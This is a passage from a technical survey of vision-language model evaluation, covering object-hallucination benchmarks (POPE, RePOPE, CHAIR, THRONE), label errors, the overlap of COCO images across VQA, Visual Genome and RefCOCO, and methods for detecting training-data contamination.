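| Answer "no", all versions | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The wrong "yes" labels mostly involve lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels involve easily missed objects, such as a person behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. Ambiguous cases include whether a teddy bear is a bear. The imbalance between the two kinds of error fits COCO's labelling procedure, in which one worker's mark could be enough to label a doubtful object as present. Errors are more common among popular and adversarial "no" questions, because these name objects likely to be in the picture.

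Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models on both versions. The table shows six of the models, with scores averaged over the three ways of choosing absent objects. The last two columns use the original labels.

| Model | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) | "Yes" to objects labelled present | "Yes" to objects labelled absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
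| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 (1) | 91.3 (10) | 93.5% | 14.4% |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0 (2) | 94.1 (3) | 86.0% | 5.1% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 (3) | 94.2 (1) | 86.3% | 5.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7 (4) | 91.1 (12) | 92.1% | 13.6% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 (12) | 94.1 (2) | 83.1% | 4.3% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4 (14) | 92.9 (4) | 79.7% | 2.7% |

The models that rose had answered "yes" less often. On the original labels, Ovis2-4B seemed to miss 206 of the 1,500 objects labelled present, but most of those answers were correct or defensible, and only 56 misses remained after the correction. InternVL2.5-26B's misses fell by less, from 98 to 12, and it still said "yes" to more than twice as many absent objects as Ovis2-4B.

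Label errors only partly explain the change in ranking. The top ten models were originally within 1.3 points of each other, and InternVL2.5-26B's lead depended on the use of F1, which favors models that often answer "yes". By accuracy, Ovis2-4B was already ahead on the original labels, with 90.3% to 89.5%.

The error rates also limit what a high score on the original POPE can mean. A model that perceived every picture perfectly would still disagree with the wrong labels. Its F1 would be about 94 if it agreed with every ambiguous label and about 89 if it agreed with half of them. Differences between models that score around 90 may therefore reflect how they treat doubtful labels. InternVL2.5-26B affirmed 93.5% of the objects labelled present, but at most 90.7% of those labels are defensible, so at least 40 of its answers were marked correct when they were wrong.

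Correcting the labels doesn't make the questions harder. Neuhaus and Hein note that many models get more than 90% of both the "yes" and "no" questions right, and they recommend using harder tests as well.

### Which objects models invent

Li and colleagues based POPE's popular and adversarial versions on a pattern they had seen in generated captions. In four models' captions, between 42% and 55% of the invented objects in an average image belonged to COCO's ten most frequent categories. That share is striking because frequent objects are absent from fewer pictures, so models have fewer chances to invent them.

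Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, found the same tendency in five models' captions of 2,000 COCO images. They used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, to measure how similar each invented object was to other objects. For every model, the invented objects were more similar to COCO's three most frequent objects than to the objects in the picture. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because an invented person matches the frequent category "person" exactly, while an object that is truly absent can't exactly match anything in the picture. Still, the three most frequent objects could dominate the result only if models invented them often.

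The text a model has already written also affects which objects it invents. In LLaVA's captions, 20% of the invented objects were the ones that most often accompany an object mentioned earlier in the same caption. For mPLUG-Owl, the figure was 16%.

Li and colleagues suspect that models learn these habits from instruction data made from COCO images. That is plausible, but neither study varied how often an object appeared in training. People, chairs and tables are also common in other photographs, so a model might pick up the same habit from those. A few of the objects counted as invented may actually be in the picture, since workers sometimes missed people in the background.

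### Beyond 80 categories

CHAIR only checks for objects in COCO's 80 categories, so if a long description of a kitchen mentions a window, a curtain and a doormat that aren't there, CHAIR won't count them as errors. POPE has no questions about them either. Datta and Sundararaman compared CHAIR-style word matching with their own reading of LLaVA's captions for 100 images, and the word matching found only 59% of the objects that the captions mentioned.

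To fix this, they had a language model list every object in a caption and four vision-and-language models vote on whether each unlisted object was in the picture. In a manual check of 259 such objects, the vote was right for 93%. But all four voting models were among the five being tested, so each helped judge its own captions.

Word matching can also produce false matches. Kaul and colleagues note that CHAIR counts a "toilet seat" as a chair. When one model described a fruit display as inviting to "customers" and "shoppers", CHAIR recorded an invented person, although the description doesn't claim that anyone is in the picture.

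The THRONE benchmark replaces word matching with language models. The model under test describes each of the 5,000 images in COCO's 2017 validation set in detail. Three sizes of the language model FLAN-T5 then receive the description, without the image, and judge whether it implies that a given object is present. They do this for all 80 object categories, with three wordings of the question, and THRONE uses the result only if all nine answers about an object agree. According to human judgements, 96% of the hallucinations that THRONE reported were real, compared with 91% for CHAIR.

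THRONE also counts omissions, which closes the loophole of saying almost nothing. Its main score combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}.$$

Kaul and colleagues calculate precision and recall for each category and average them, so that "person" doesn't dominate the average. LLaVA-1.5 had a precision of 69.9% and a recall of 56.4%, for a score of 66.8. Even for the best of the 11 models, roughly one in five of the objects mentioned was not in the image.

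THRONE and POPE ranked the 11 models differently, with a rank correlation of 0.2. LLaVA-1.5 had a higher F1 than LLaVA-1.3 on POPE (86.1 versus 73.0) but a lower score on THRONE (66.8 versus 76.5). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7, but the LLaVA example shows that progress on yes-or-no questions doesn't guarantee more accurate descriptions.

This is compatible with a check by Li and colleagues, who found that a model's POPE answers matched its captions. A model may say "yes" to many absent objects when asked about them but never mention them in its captions, which lowers its POPE score without making the captions less accurate. In the check, InstructBLIP said "yes" to all 664 objects it had mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 to 961 of 1,034. Each model said "no" to more than 1,300 objects, of which InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none and MiniGPT-4's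 only five.

Kaul and colleagues also criticise POPE for asking about at most 12 of the 80 categories per image. They asked about every category in all 5,000 images, and LLaVA-1.3's F1 dropped from 73.0 to 14.3. They conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination. Most of that drop is arithmetic, though. Half of POPE's questions are about present objects, but an average COCO image contains only about 3.5 of the 80 categories. Suppose a model affirms 99% of present objects and 10% of absent ones. Its precision is

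$$\frac{0.99}{0.99+0.10} \approx 91\% \quad\text{in POPE, and}\quad \frac{0.99\times 3.5}{0.99\times 3.5+0.10\times 76.5} \approx 31\%$$

with every category included, although its behaviour is the same. LLaVA-1.3's published scores imply that it affirmed about 71% of the absent objects in POPE and only around half of them in the complete version. Per question, POPE was therefore the harder test. The complete version gives a better idea of how many false objects a model would accept if someone went through the whole list.

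On COCO, THRONE uses the same closed list of object categories as CHAIR. Kaul and colleagues therefore repeated it on 5,110 images from Objects365, a collection with more categories that is rarely used for training these models. Every model scored lower, and the best score fell from 77.5 to 51.5. The models' ranking stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.90 after the researchers excluded one outlier. The short list may therefore distort comparisons between models less than it distorts estimates of how often they hallucinate.

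*DASH-B*, one of the harder tests that Neuhaus and Hein recommend, uses POPE's yes-or-no format but not COCO's photographs. It comes from *DASH* (2025), a method that automatically searches ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, for pictures that cause a model to report an object that isn't there. One version of the search starts from text written by a language model, and the other from artificial images designed to cause this error in the model under test. Both then look for real photographs that have the same effect and group similar ones, which can reveal a systematic weakness, such as a kind of scene in which a model repeatedly reports a dining table that isn't there.

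A search like this can cover far more kinds of objects and scenes than COCO. But it is designed to collect failures, so an error rate on its images is a poor estimate of how often a model hallucinates on ordinary photographs. The models used in the search may also do worse than others on these images, because the search selected images that fooled them.

### Two names for many different tests

Researchers still use both tests, but "POPE" and "CHAIR" now refer to several procedures. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses only POPE's popular version, with 3,000 questions, after training models on about 160,000 similar questions about COCO images. Tiwari and colleagues use 9,000 questions. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses 27,000 because it adds images from two other collections. A POPE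 score from the popular version alone isn't comparable with an average that also includes the easier random questions and the harder adversarial ones.

CHAIR varies even more, since researchers also choose the caption length and how the model selects words. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 on 500 random COCO images, with captions of up to 140 tokens. The unmodified model's CHAIR$_s$ was 47.8% when it always output the likeliest next token, 50.8% when it compared several candidate texts, and 56.6% when it sampled from the likelier tokens. That 8.8-point spread is larger than the 7.8-point improvement from their method in the first setting. With only 500 captions, each score also has a margin of error of more than four points.

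Jana and colleagues warn that shorter captions alone can lower CHAIR$_s$, so they also report recall, the share of the objects present that the captions mention. One competing method cut Qwen-VL-Chat's CHAIR$_s$ from 46.6% to 31.0%, a larger drop than their own method's, which reached 40.8%. But the competing method lowered recall by 3.2 points, while theirs raised it by 1.8 points.

Tiwari and colleagues let captions run to about 200 tokens and used 4,946 images. They describe these as the full 2014 validation split, but that split has 40,504 images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they report a CHAIR$_s$ of 31.4% and a CHAIR$_i$ of 65.3%. In a smaller run, the model's captions mentioned about 2.5 COCO objects on average. At that rate, the two percentages would require an average of more than five invented objects in each caption that had any. The two labels were probably swapped, which would put the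 share of captions with invented objects at 65.3%. Compared with the 46.6% that Jana and colleagues report for the older Qwen-VL-Chat, the printed 31.4% suggests a large improvement, but 65.3% would suggest a large decline.

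## Many benchmarks, one source: shared images and training exposure

POPE and CHAIR each refer to several procedures, and datasets with unrelated names can contain the same photographs. COCO supplied the photographs for VQA, Visual7W, RefCOCO and POPE, so a reader might mistake a model's good results on all four for four separate pieces of evidence.

### COCO photographs under other names

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) tests models with free-form questions about COCO's photographs and does not use the captions. Its 204,721 images are the 123,287 with public captions and 81,434 from a test set about twice the size of the one with hidden captions. Workers wrote three questions per image and were told to stump a "smart robot" that could already name every object. Ten other people answered each question.

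COCO-QA uses both COCO's images and its captions. According to the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a program turned the captions into 117,684 questions, about 70% of them about objects. The questions could only cover things that captioners had mentioned, and their grammar was often garbled. One begins "What does an intersection show on one side and two double-decker buses".

*Visual Genome* (2016) adds region descriptions, object attributes and relations to 108,249 images, all of them COCO images that also appear in YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr files. Later descriptions could suggest that some came from outside COCO. The survey lists the sources as "COCO, YFCC", and Hudson and Manning (2019) write in *GQA* that the images come from COCO and Flickr. GQA consists of 22 million questions that a program generated from Visual Genome's annotations, plus a test set based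 on about 5,000 further images with private annotations. *Visual7W* (2015) uses 47,300 of Visual Genome's images. SCoDA, the 2026 test of word combinations, also takes its images from Visual Genome, so it uses COCO's photographs but not its captions.

To build VisDial, Das, Kottur and colleagues (*Visual Dialog*, 2016) had pairs of workers chat about an image. One worker saw only a COCO caption and asked ten questions, which the other answered while looking at the image. The first version covers about 123,000 COCO images. Because each dialogue includes a caption, using COCO's test images would have made private captions public, so the researchers planned to use new photographs for their test set. According to *Making History Matter* (2019), version 1.0 has training dialogues about COCO images and validation and test dialogues about some 10,000 similar photographs from Flickr. Whether a VisDial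 score was measured on COCO images therefore depends on the version.

In *12-in-1*, Lu, Goswami and colleagues (2019) wanted to train one model on 12 datasets, so they checked what percentage of each dataset's test images were in the training or validation sets of the others. The table shows some of the results.

| Test images from | In VQA 2.0 | In COCO retrieval | In Visual Genome questions | In GQA |
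|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO retrieval | 100 | 0 | 43 | 33 |
| RefCOCO | 100 | 100 | 36 | 27 |
| RefCOCOg | 100 | 100 | 41 | 31 |
| Visual7W | 50 | 48 | 100 | 79 |
| VQA 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model trained on the questions in VQA 2.0, a revised version of VQA, may have seen every image in the COCO retrieval test. VQA's test images don't have this problem, because they come from COCO's official test set, whose captions and labels are private.

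Such overlap can expose a model to test answers during training. Lu and colleagues give the example of a model that learns in training that a phrase about a blue striped ball belongs to a certain image, and later has to name the colour of the striped ball in that image. They removed all test images from every training set, which reduced their training data by about 11%. *VoLTA* (2022) describes a similar precaution.

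It is less clear how much the overlap raises scores. Lu and colleagues' single-dataset models averaged 67.25 when trained on the full data and 67.03 when trained on the cleaned data. But even the full training set for each model contained none of its own test images, so the small drop probably reflects the smaller amount of data. Measuring the effect of the overlap would require training a model on all 12 datasets without cleaning them.

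### RefCOCO: finding the region a phrase names

RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg test grounding in the narrow sense. The model gets an image and a phrase such as "far left person" and has to draw a box around the object it describes. The phrases don't come from COCO's captions. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) explains that those in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ come from a two-player game in which one player wrote a phrase and the other guessed which object it meant. In RefCOCO+, players couldn't use location words. For RefCOCOg, workers wrote longer expressions without time pressure, and other workers then tried to click on the object described. If they picked the wrong one, the researchers collected another expression.

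A model's box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box exceeds 0.5:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one box}}.$$

If a box is the right size but shifted sideways by a third of its width, its IoU is exactly 0.5, because the two boxes overlap by two-thirds of a box's area and together cover four-thirds of it.

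In *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) checked the validation and test sets by hand. They found errors in 14% of RefCOCO's items, 24% of RefCOCO+'s and 5% of RefCOCOg's, including typos, phrases that don't fit the object and badly drawn boxes. Removing these items raised every model's score by 1.6 to 3.1 points.

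Most of the errors evidently didn't stop a model from getting the item right. CogVLM-Grounding scored 92.44% on RefCOCO's 21,586 items and 94.58% on the 18,532 that remained after cleaning, so it must have got about 2,430 of the 3,054 faulty items right, or 79%. A typo such as "right teddy bea" still makes clear which toy the player meant. The models' ranking stayed the same on all three sets, whereas correcting POPE's labels changed the ranking considerably.

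A more serious problem is that the tests have become easy. Many models already scored above 90% in 2024. Expressions in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ average only 3.6 words, and if a picture contains one woman, a model can find the "lady" just by recognising a woman. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit point to a newer version, gRefCOCO, in which a phrase can describe one object, several or none.

### Why agreement between benchmarks can mislead

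A developer might present high scores on POPE, SugarCrepe, VQA and RefCOCO as evidence that a model grounds language in general. The argument has two premises:

1. The model does well on several benchmarks.
2. The benchmarks are independent, so a flaw that inflates one score is unlikely to inflate the others.

Suppose a model that doesn't ground language well has a 20% chance of a high score on each of four benchmarks. If the benchmarks are independent, its chance of scoring high on all four is $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, so four high scores would be strong evidence of grounding. But if the same flaw inflates all four scores, the chance is still 20%, and the last three scores provide no evidence beyond the first.

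Published scores can show that a model does well on several benchmarks, but those results are not fully independent evidence if the benchmarks share COCO's images, captions or labels. A flaw in any of these can affect several tests. For example, the three most common subjects among Visual Genome's images are skiers, ballplayers and rackets. A model that is unusually good with sports photographs may have an advantage on every benchmark that uses these images, as may a model that saw them in training.

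The dependence is only partial, because each dataset's text has its own problems. Das and colleagues report that always answering "yes" to VQA questions that start with "Do you see a" gives 87% accuracy. The people who wrote those questions could see the image, so they seldom asked about things that weren't there, such as a clock tower in a photograph without one. VisDial shares photographs with VQA, but this shortcut works less well there because the person asking can't see the image.

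A standard formula shows how quickly such dependence reduces the value of additional tests. Call the amount by which a test overstates or understates a model's general ability its error. If $n$ tests have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

With $m$ independent tests it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent tests:

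$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

| Correlation between errors ($r$) | Effective number for ten tests | Upper limit for any number of tests ($1/r$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At $r = 0.5$, ten tests are equivalent to about 1.82 independent ones. Adding an eleventh test of the same kind raises that figure only to 1.83, while adding one with unrelated errors would raise it to 2.82, provided that the average weights each source correctly.

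These values of $r$ are assumptions. The correlation between models' scores on two benchmarks is not a valid estimate of $r$, because two perfect tests of grounding would also rank models the same way. Estimating $r$ would require a trustworthy measure of general grounding to compare the scores with. The true value also differs between pairs of benchmarks, and is probably higher for POPE and CHAIR, which share both images and labels, than for POPE and VQA, which share only images.

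### What a model may have seen in training

"The model trained on COCO" can refer to several kinds of exposure. The table shows what a model could learn from each, using the car-park photograph as an example.

| Seen in training | What the model could remember | Tests it would help with most |
|---|---|---|
| The image alone | What the scene looks like | Few, since no answer comes with it |
| The captions | People are fitting luggage into an SUV | Retrieval, FOIL-COCO, SugarCrepe |
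| The object labels | The picture contains a bicycle | POPE, CHAIR |
| The test item | The answer to "Is there a bicycle in the image?" is "yes" | The test it comes from |

Keeping test images out of the training data prevents all of these, but a model trained on COCO's captions still has an advantage. It learns their style, which helps it pick out true captions even for new images, as the text-only captioner showed. The images are also hard to keep out of web-scale training data because they were on Flickr before COCO existed.

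GPT-4 wrote the instruction data for LLaVA, a widely used open model, from COCO's captions and object labels, without seeing the images. The description of the car-park photograph is one example. LLaVA then trained on these texts together with the images, so it learned from the same kinds of captions and labels that CHAIR uses as its answer key, including their errors. Any detail GPT-4 added to the captions and labels was a guess, so some of the training text may describe things that aren't in the picture.

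Training on COCO makes it harder to find unseen images for a test. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained part of LLaVA-1.5 further on 5,000 examples from these data and tested it on 5,000 other images from COCO's training set. The two sets don't overlap, but LLaVA-1.5 had already trained on COCO data, so it may have seen many of the test images before. The comparison before and after the extra training is still fair, since both versions had the same earlier exposure, but the hallucination rates themselves are a poor guide to how the model would do on new photographs.

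### Testing models for signs of exposure

Developers often don't publish their training data, so researchers look for signs of exposure in a model's answers. In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested for exposure to COCO's captions. They reworded each caption by translating it into Chinese and back into English, then hid a keyword in both the original and the reworded caption. The model was shown the image and had to fill in the missing word. A model that has memorized the original caption should do worse on the reworded one.

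For example, the car-park caption "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV" might be paraphrased as "People are trying to put all their baggage into an SUV". If the test removes "luggage" from the original and "baggage" from the paraphrase, a model that memorized the original may answer "luggage" both times and get only the first right. But a model that was not trained on the caption could also reasonably answer "luggage" for the paraphrase, and the test would mark it wrong too because it requires an exact match.

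To check the method, Song and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 without COCO's training captions and compared it with one trained with them. They then tested 12 existing models on 1,000 captions from COCO's 2017 validation set. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Original captions | Reworded captions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 trained without COCO captions | 32.5 | 31.9 | −0.6 |
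| LLaVA-1.5 trained with them | 38.1 | 34.9 | −3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.1 | 54.4 | −3.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.7 | 51.0 | −2.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.5 | 55.3 | −2.2 |
| InternVL2-8B | 53.3 | 51.9 | −1.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (existing model) | 34.6 | 34.0 | −0.6 |
| Phi-3-vision | 38.8 | 39.3 | +0.5 |

Song and colleagues count a drop of at least 1.1 points as a sign of exposure, and seven of the 12 models had a drop that large. They conclude that exposure is common and that the commercial models generally show more of it.

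The check provides good evidence that training on COCO's captions raises scores. The version trained on them did 5.6 points better on the original wording and 3.0 points better on the reworded captions. But it had trained on COCO's training captions, not the validation captions in the test, so its larger drop on the reworded captions probably reflects familiarity with COCO's usual wording. A similar drop in GPT-4o therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o had seen the captions in the test.

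The method also seems to miss actual exposure. LLaVA-1.5's standard training data include COCO captions, yet the existing model's score fell by only 0.6 points, the same drop as for the version trained without them.

Chance could account for much of the variation. When Song and colleagues reworded the captions, 23.1% of GPT-4o's answers went from right to wrong and 19.4% went from wrong to right. With 1,000 captions, the 3.7-point difference has a margin of error of about four points. Most of the 12 models lost accuracy, but they would all tend to do so if the rewording made the gaps slightly harder to fill. The results also probably contain an error, because VILA's four figures for COCO are identical to its four for another collection.

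Song and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk too, that a model may have seen the captions and still answer the reworded versions correctly.

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, change the image instead of the text. In one example, they replace a speed-limit sign so that the right answer changes from 35 to 45. A model that reads the sign will answer 45, while one that has memorised the item will tend to answer 35. After they trained Qwen2-VL-7B three times over on the questions in MMStar, it scored 99.0% on the original images but only 56.0% on the altered ones. Without that training, the model scored 62.0% on the original images and 78.2% on the altered ones.

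The altered images are therefore easier for a model that hasn't seen the test. A model with slight exposure might also do better on them, and the method would then fail to detect the exposure. Park and colleagues always trained their contaminated models on the whole benchmark at least once, so their results don't show how well the method detects lighter exposure.

Their study doesn't cover COCO, but the idea would suit POPE. Someone could edit the bicycle out of the car-park photograph and ask again whether the image contains a bicycle. A model that answers from memory would still output "yes".

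### Results on photographs from other sources

Exposure matters less if good results on COCO carry over to other photographs. The nocaps collection tests this for captioning models trained on COCO. Its images come from Open Images, which has 600 object classes, and many show things that COCO's captions rarely mention. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested the same models on COCO's Karpathy test images and on the nocaps images that differ most from COCO. All the models had been trained on COCO captions, and some were trained further to maximise CIDEr.

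| Model | CIDEr, COCO | CIDEr, nocaps | Captions with an invented object, COCO | Captions with an invented object, nocaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL Base | 129.3 | 83.1 | 10.0% | 21.2% |
| VinVL Base, trained for CIDEr | 140.4 | 87.5 | 10.9% | 32.1% |
| BLIP Large | 136.7 | 115.3 | 8.8% | 10.5% |
| OFA Large | 140.5 | 103.2 | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| OFA Large, trained for CIDEr | 149.5 | 113.1 | 8.1% | 12.4% |

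When trained for CIDEr, VinVL scores slightly higher than BLIP on that metric on COCO and invents objects only slightly more often. On nocaps, it scores 28 points lower and invents objects three times as often. Training OFA for CIDEr appears to make it more accurate on COCO, where fewer of its captions contain an invented object, but more of its nocaps captions contain one. Someone choosing between these models by COCO score alone would have reached the wrong conclusion about how they handle unfamiliar objects.

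The hallucination rates for the two collections aren't fully comparable, because Dai and colleagues checked for 80 kinds of object on COCO and 139 on nocaps. Before training on COCO, BLIP had also learned from far more image-text pairs than VinVL (129 million versus 6.5 million), which may explain why it does better with new objects.

In another experiment, Dai and colleagues connected eight image encoders to the same language model. The share of captions with an invented object was 2.6 to 3.2 times as high on nocaps as on COCO, but the ranking of the encoders hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.95). Rankings seem more likely to carry over from COCO to other datasets when the models differ in only one respect.

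Tests on image regions give similar evidence. Chen and colleagues built Ref-L4, a larger successor to RefCOCO, from COCO and Objects365 images. GPT-4V described each object in detail, and people corrected the descriptions. The models they tested did better on the COCO images than on the Objects365 images, even for kinds of object that both collections label. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to training, since most of the models had trained on RefCOCO data and few had trained on much of Objects365. But most of the Objects365 images the team chose had more than ten categories and 20 objects, far more than an average COCO image, so some of the gap may be due to busier pictures.

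Other comparisons have the same weakness. Models scored lower on THRONE with Objects365 images than with COCO images, and SigLIP 2 did far worse on CompoSET than on SugarCrepe, but in both cases the difficulty changed along with the image source.

To measure the effect of training exposure alone, researchers would need new photographs gathered and captioned by COCO's own procedure. VisDial's second version shows that collecting similar photographs is feasible. If a model did worse on the new photographs than on COCO's, the most likely reason would be that it had been trained on COCO's images. Researchers would still need collections such as nocaps to test models on pictures unlike COCO's.

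### What a common source makes possible

Sharing images also has advantages. If a model does well on one test and badly on another that uses the same photographs, the photographs can't explain the difference. Shared images are also needed to check whether a model that answers a question about a dog can find that same dog. Lu and colleagues tested this kind of consistency on 1,500 images that had both VQA questions and RefCOCO phrases. They paired questions with phrases and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right. Pairs with more words in common, such as a question about the largest dog and the phrase "largest dog", counted for more. Models trained separately for each task scored 55.4%, and a single model trained on all 12 datasets scored 58.3%. Training that model further on each task raised the score to 64.6%.

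Shared images also let researchers compare ways of collecting text. Visual Genome's workers described separate regions and saw earlier descriptions so that they could write something new. The researchers sorted the descriptions into 71 groups by meaning. The Visual Genome paper reports that five randomly chosen descriptions of an image came from four or five groups on average, compared with two or three for COCO's five captions. Because the images were the same, this difference must come from how the researchers collected and chose the text.

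Reuse also saves a great deal of work. Visual Genome alone needed over 33,000 workers, and later researchers can check their test items against both its annotations and COCO's. For example, COCO has no object label for windows, but a Visual Genome region description may mention one.

Finally, many people examine a popular dataset, and anyone can publish corrections. Chen and colleagues released cleaned versions of all three RefCOCO sets, and Neuhaus and Hein did the same for POPE. But corrections only help if people use them. Two years after the cleaned RefCOCO sets came out, *Interpretable Zero-shot Referring Expression Comprehension with Query-driven Scene Graphs* (2026) still attributes part of its model's performance ceiling to labelling errors in the RefCOCO sets.
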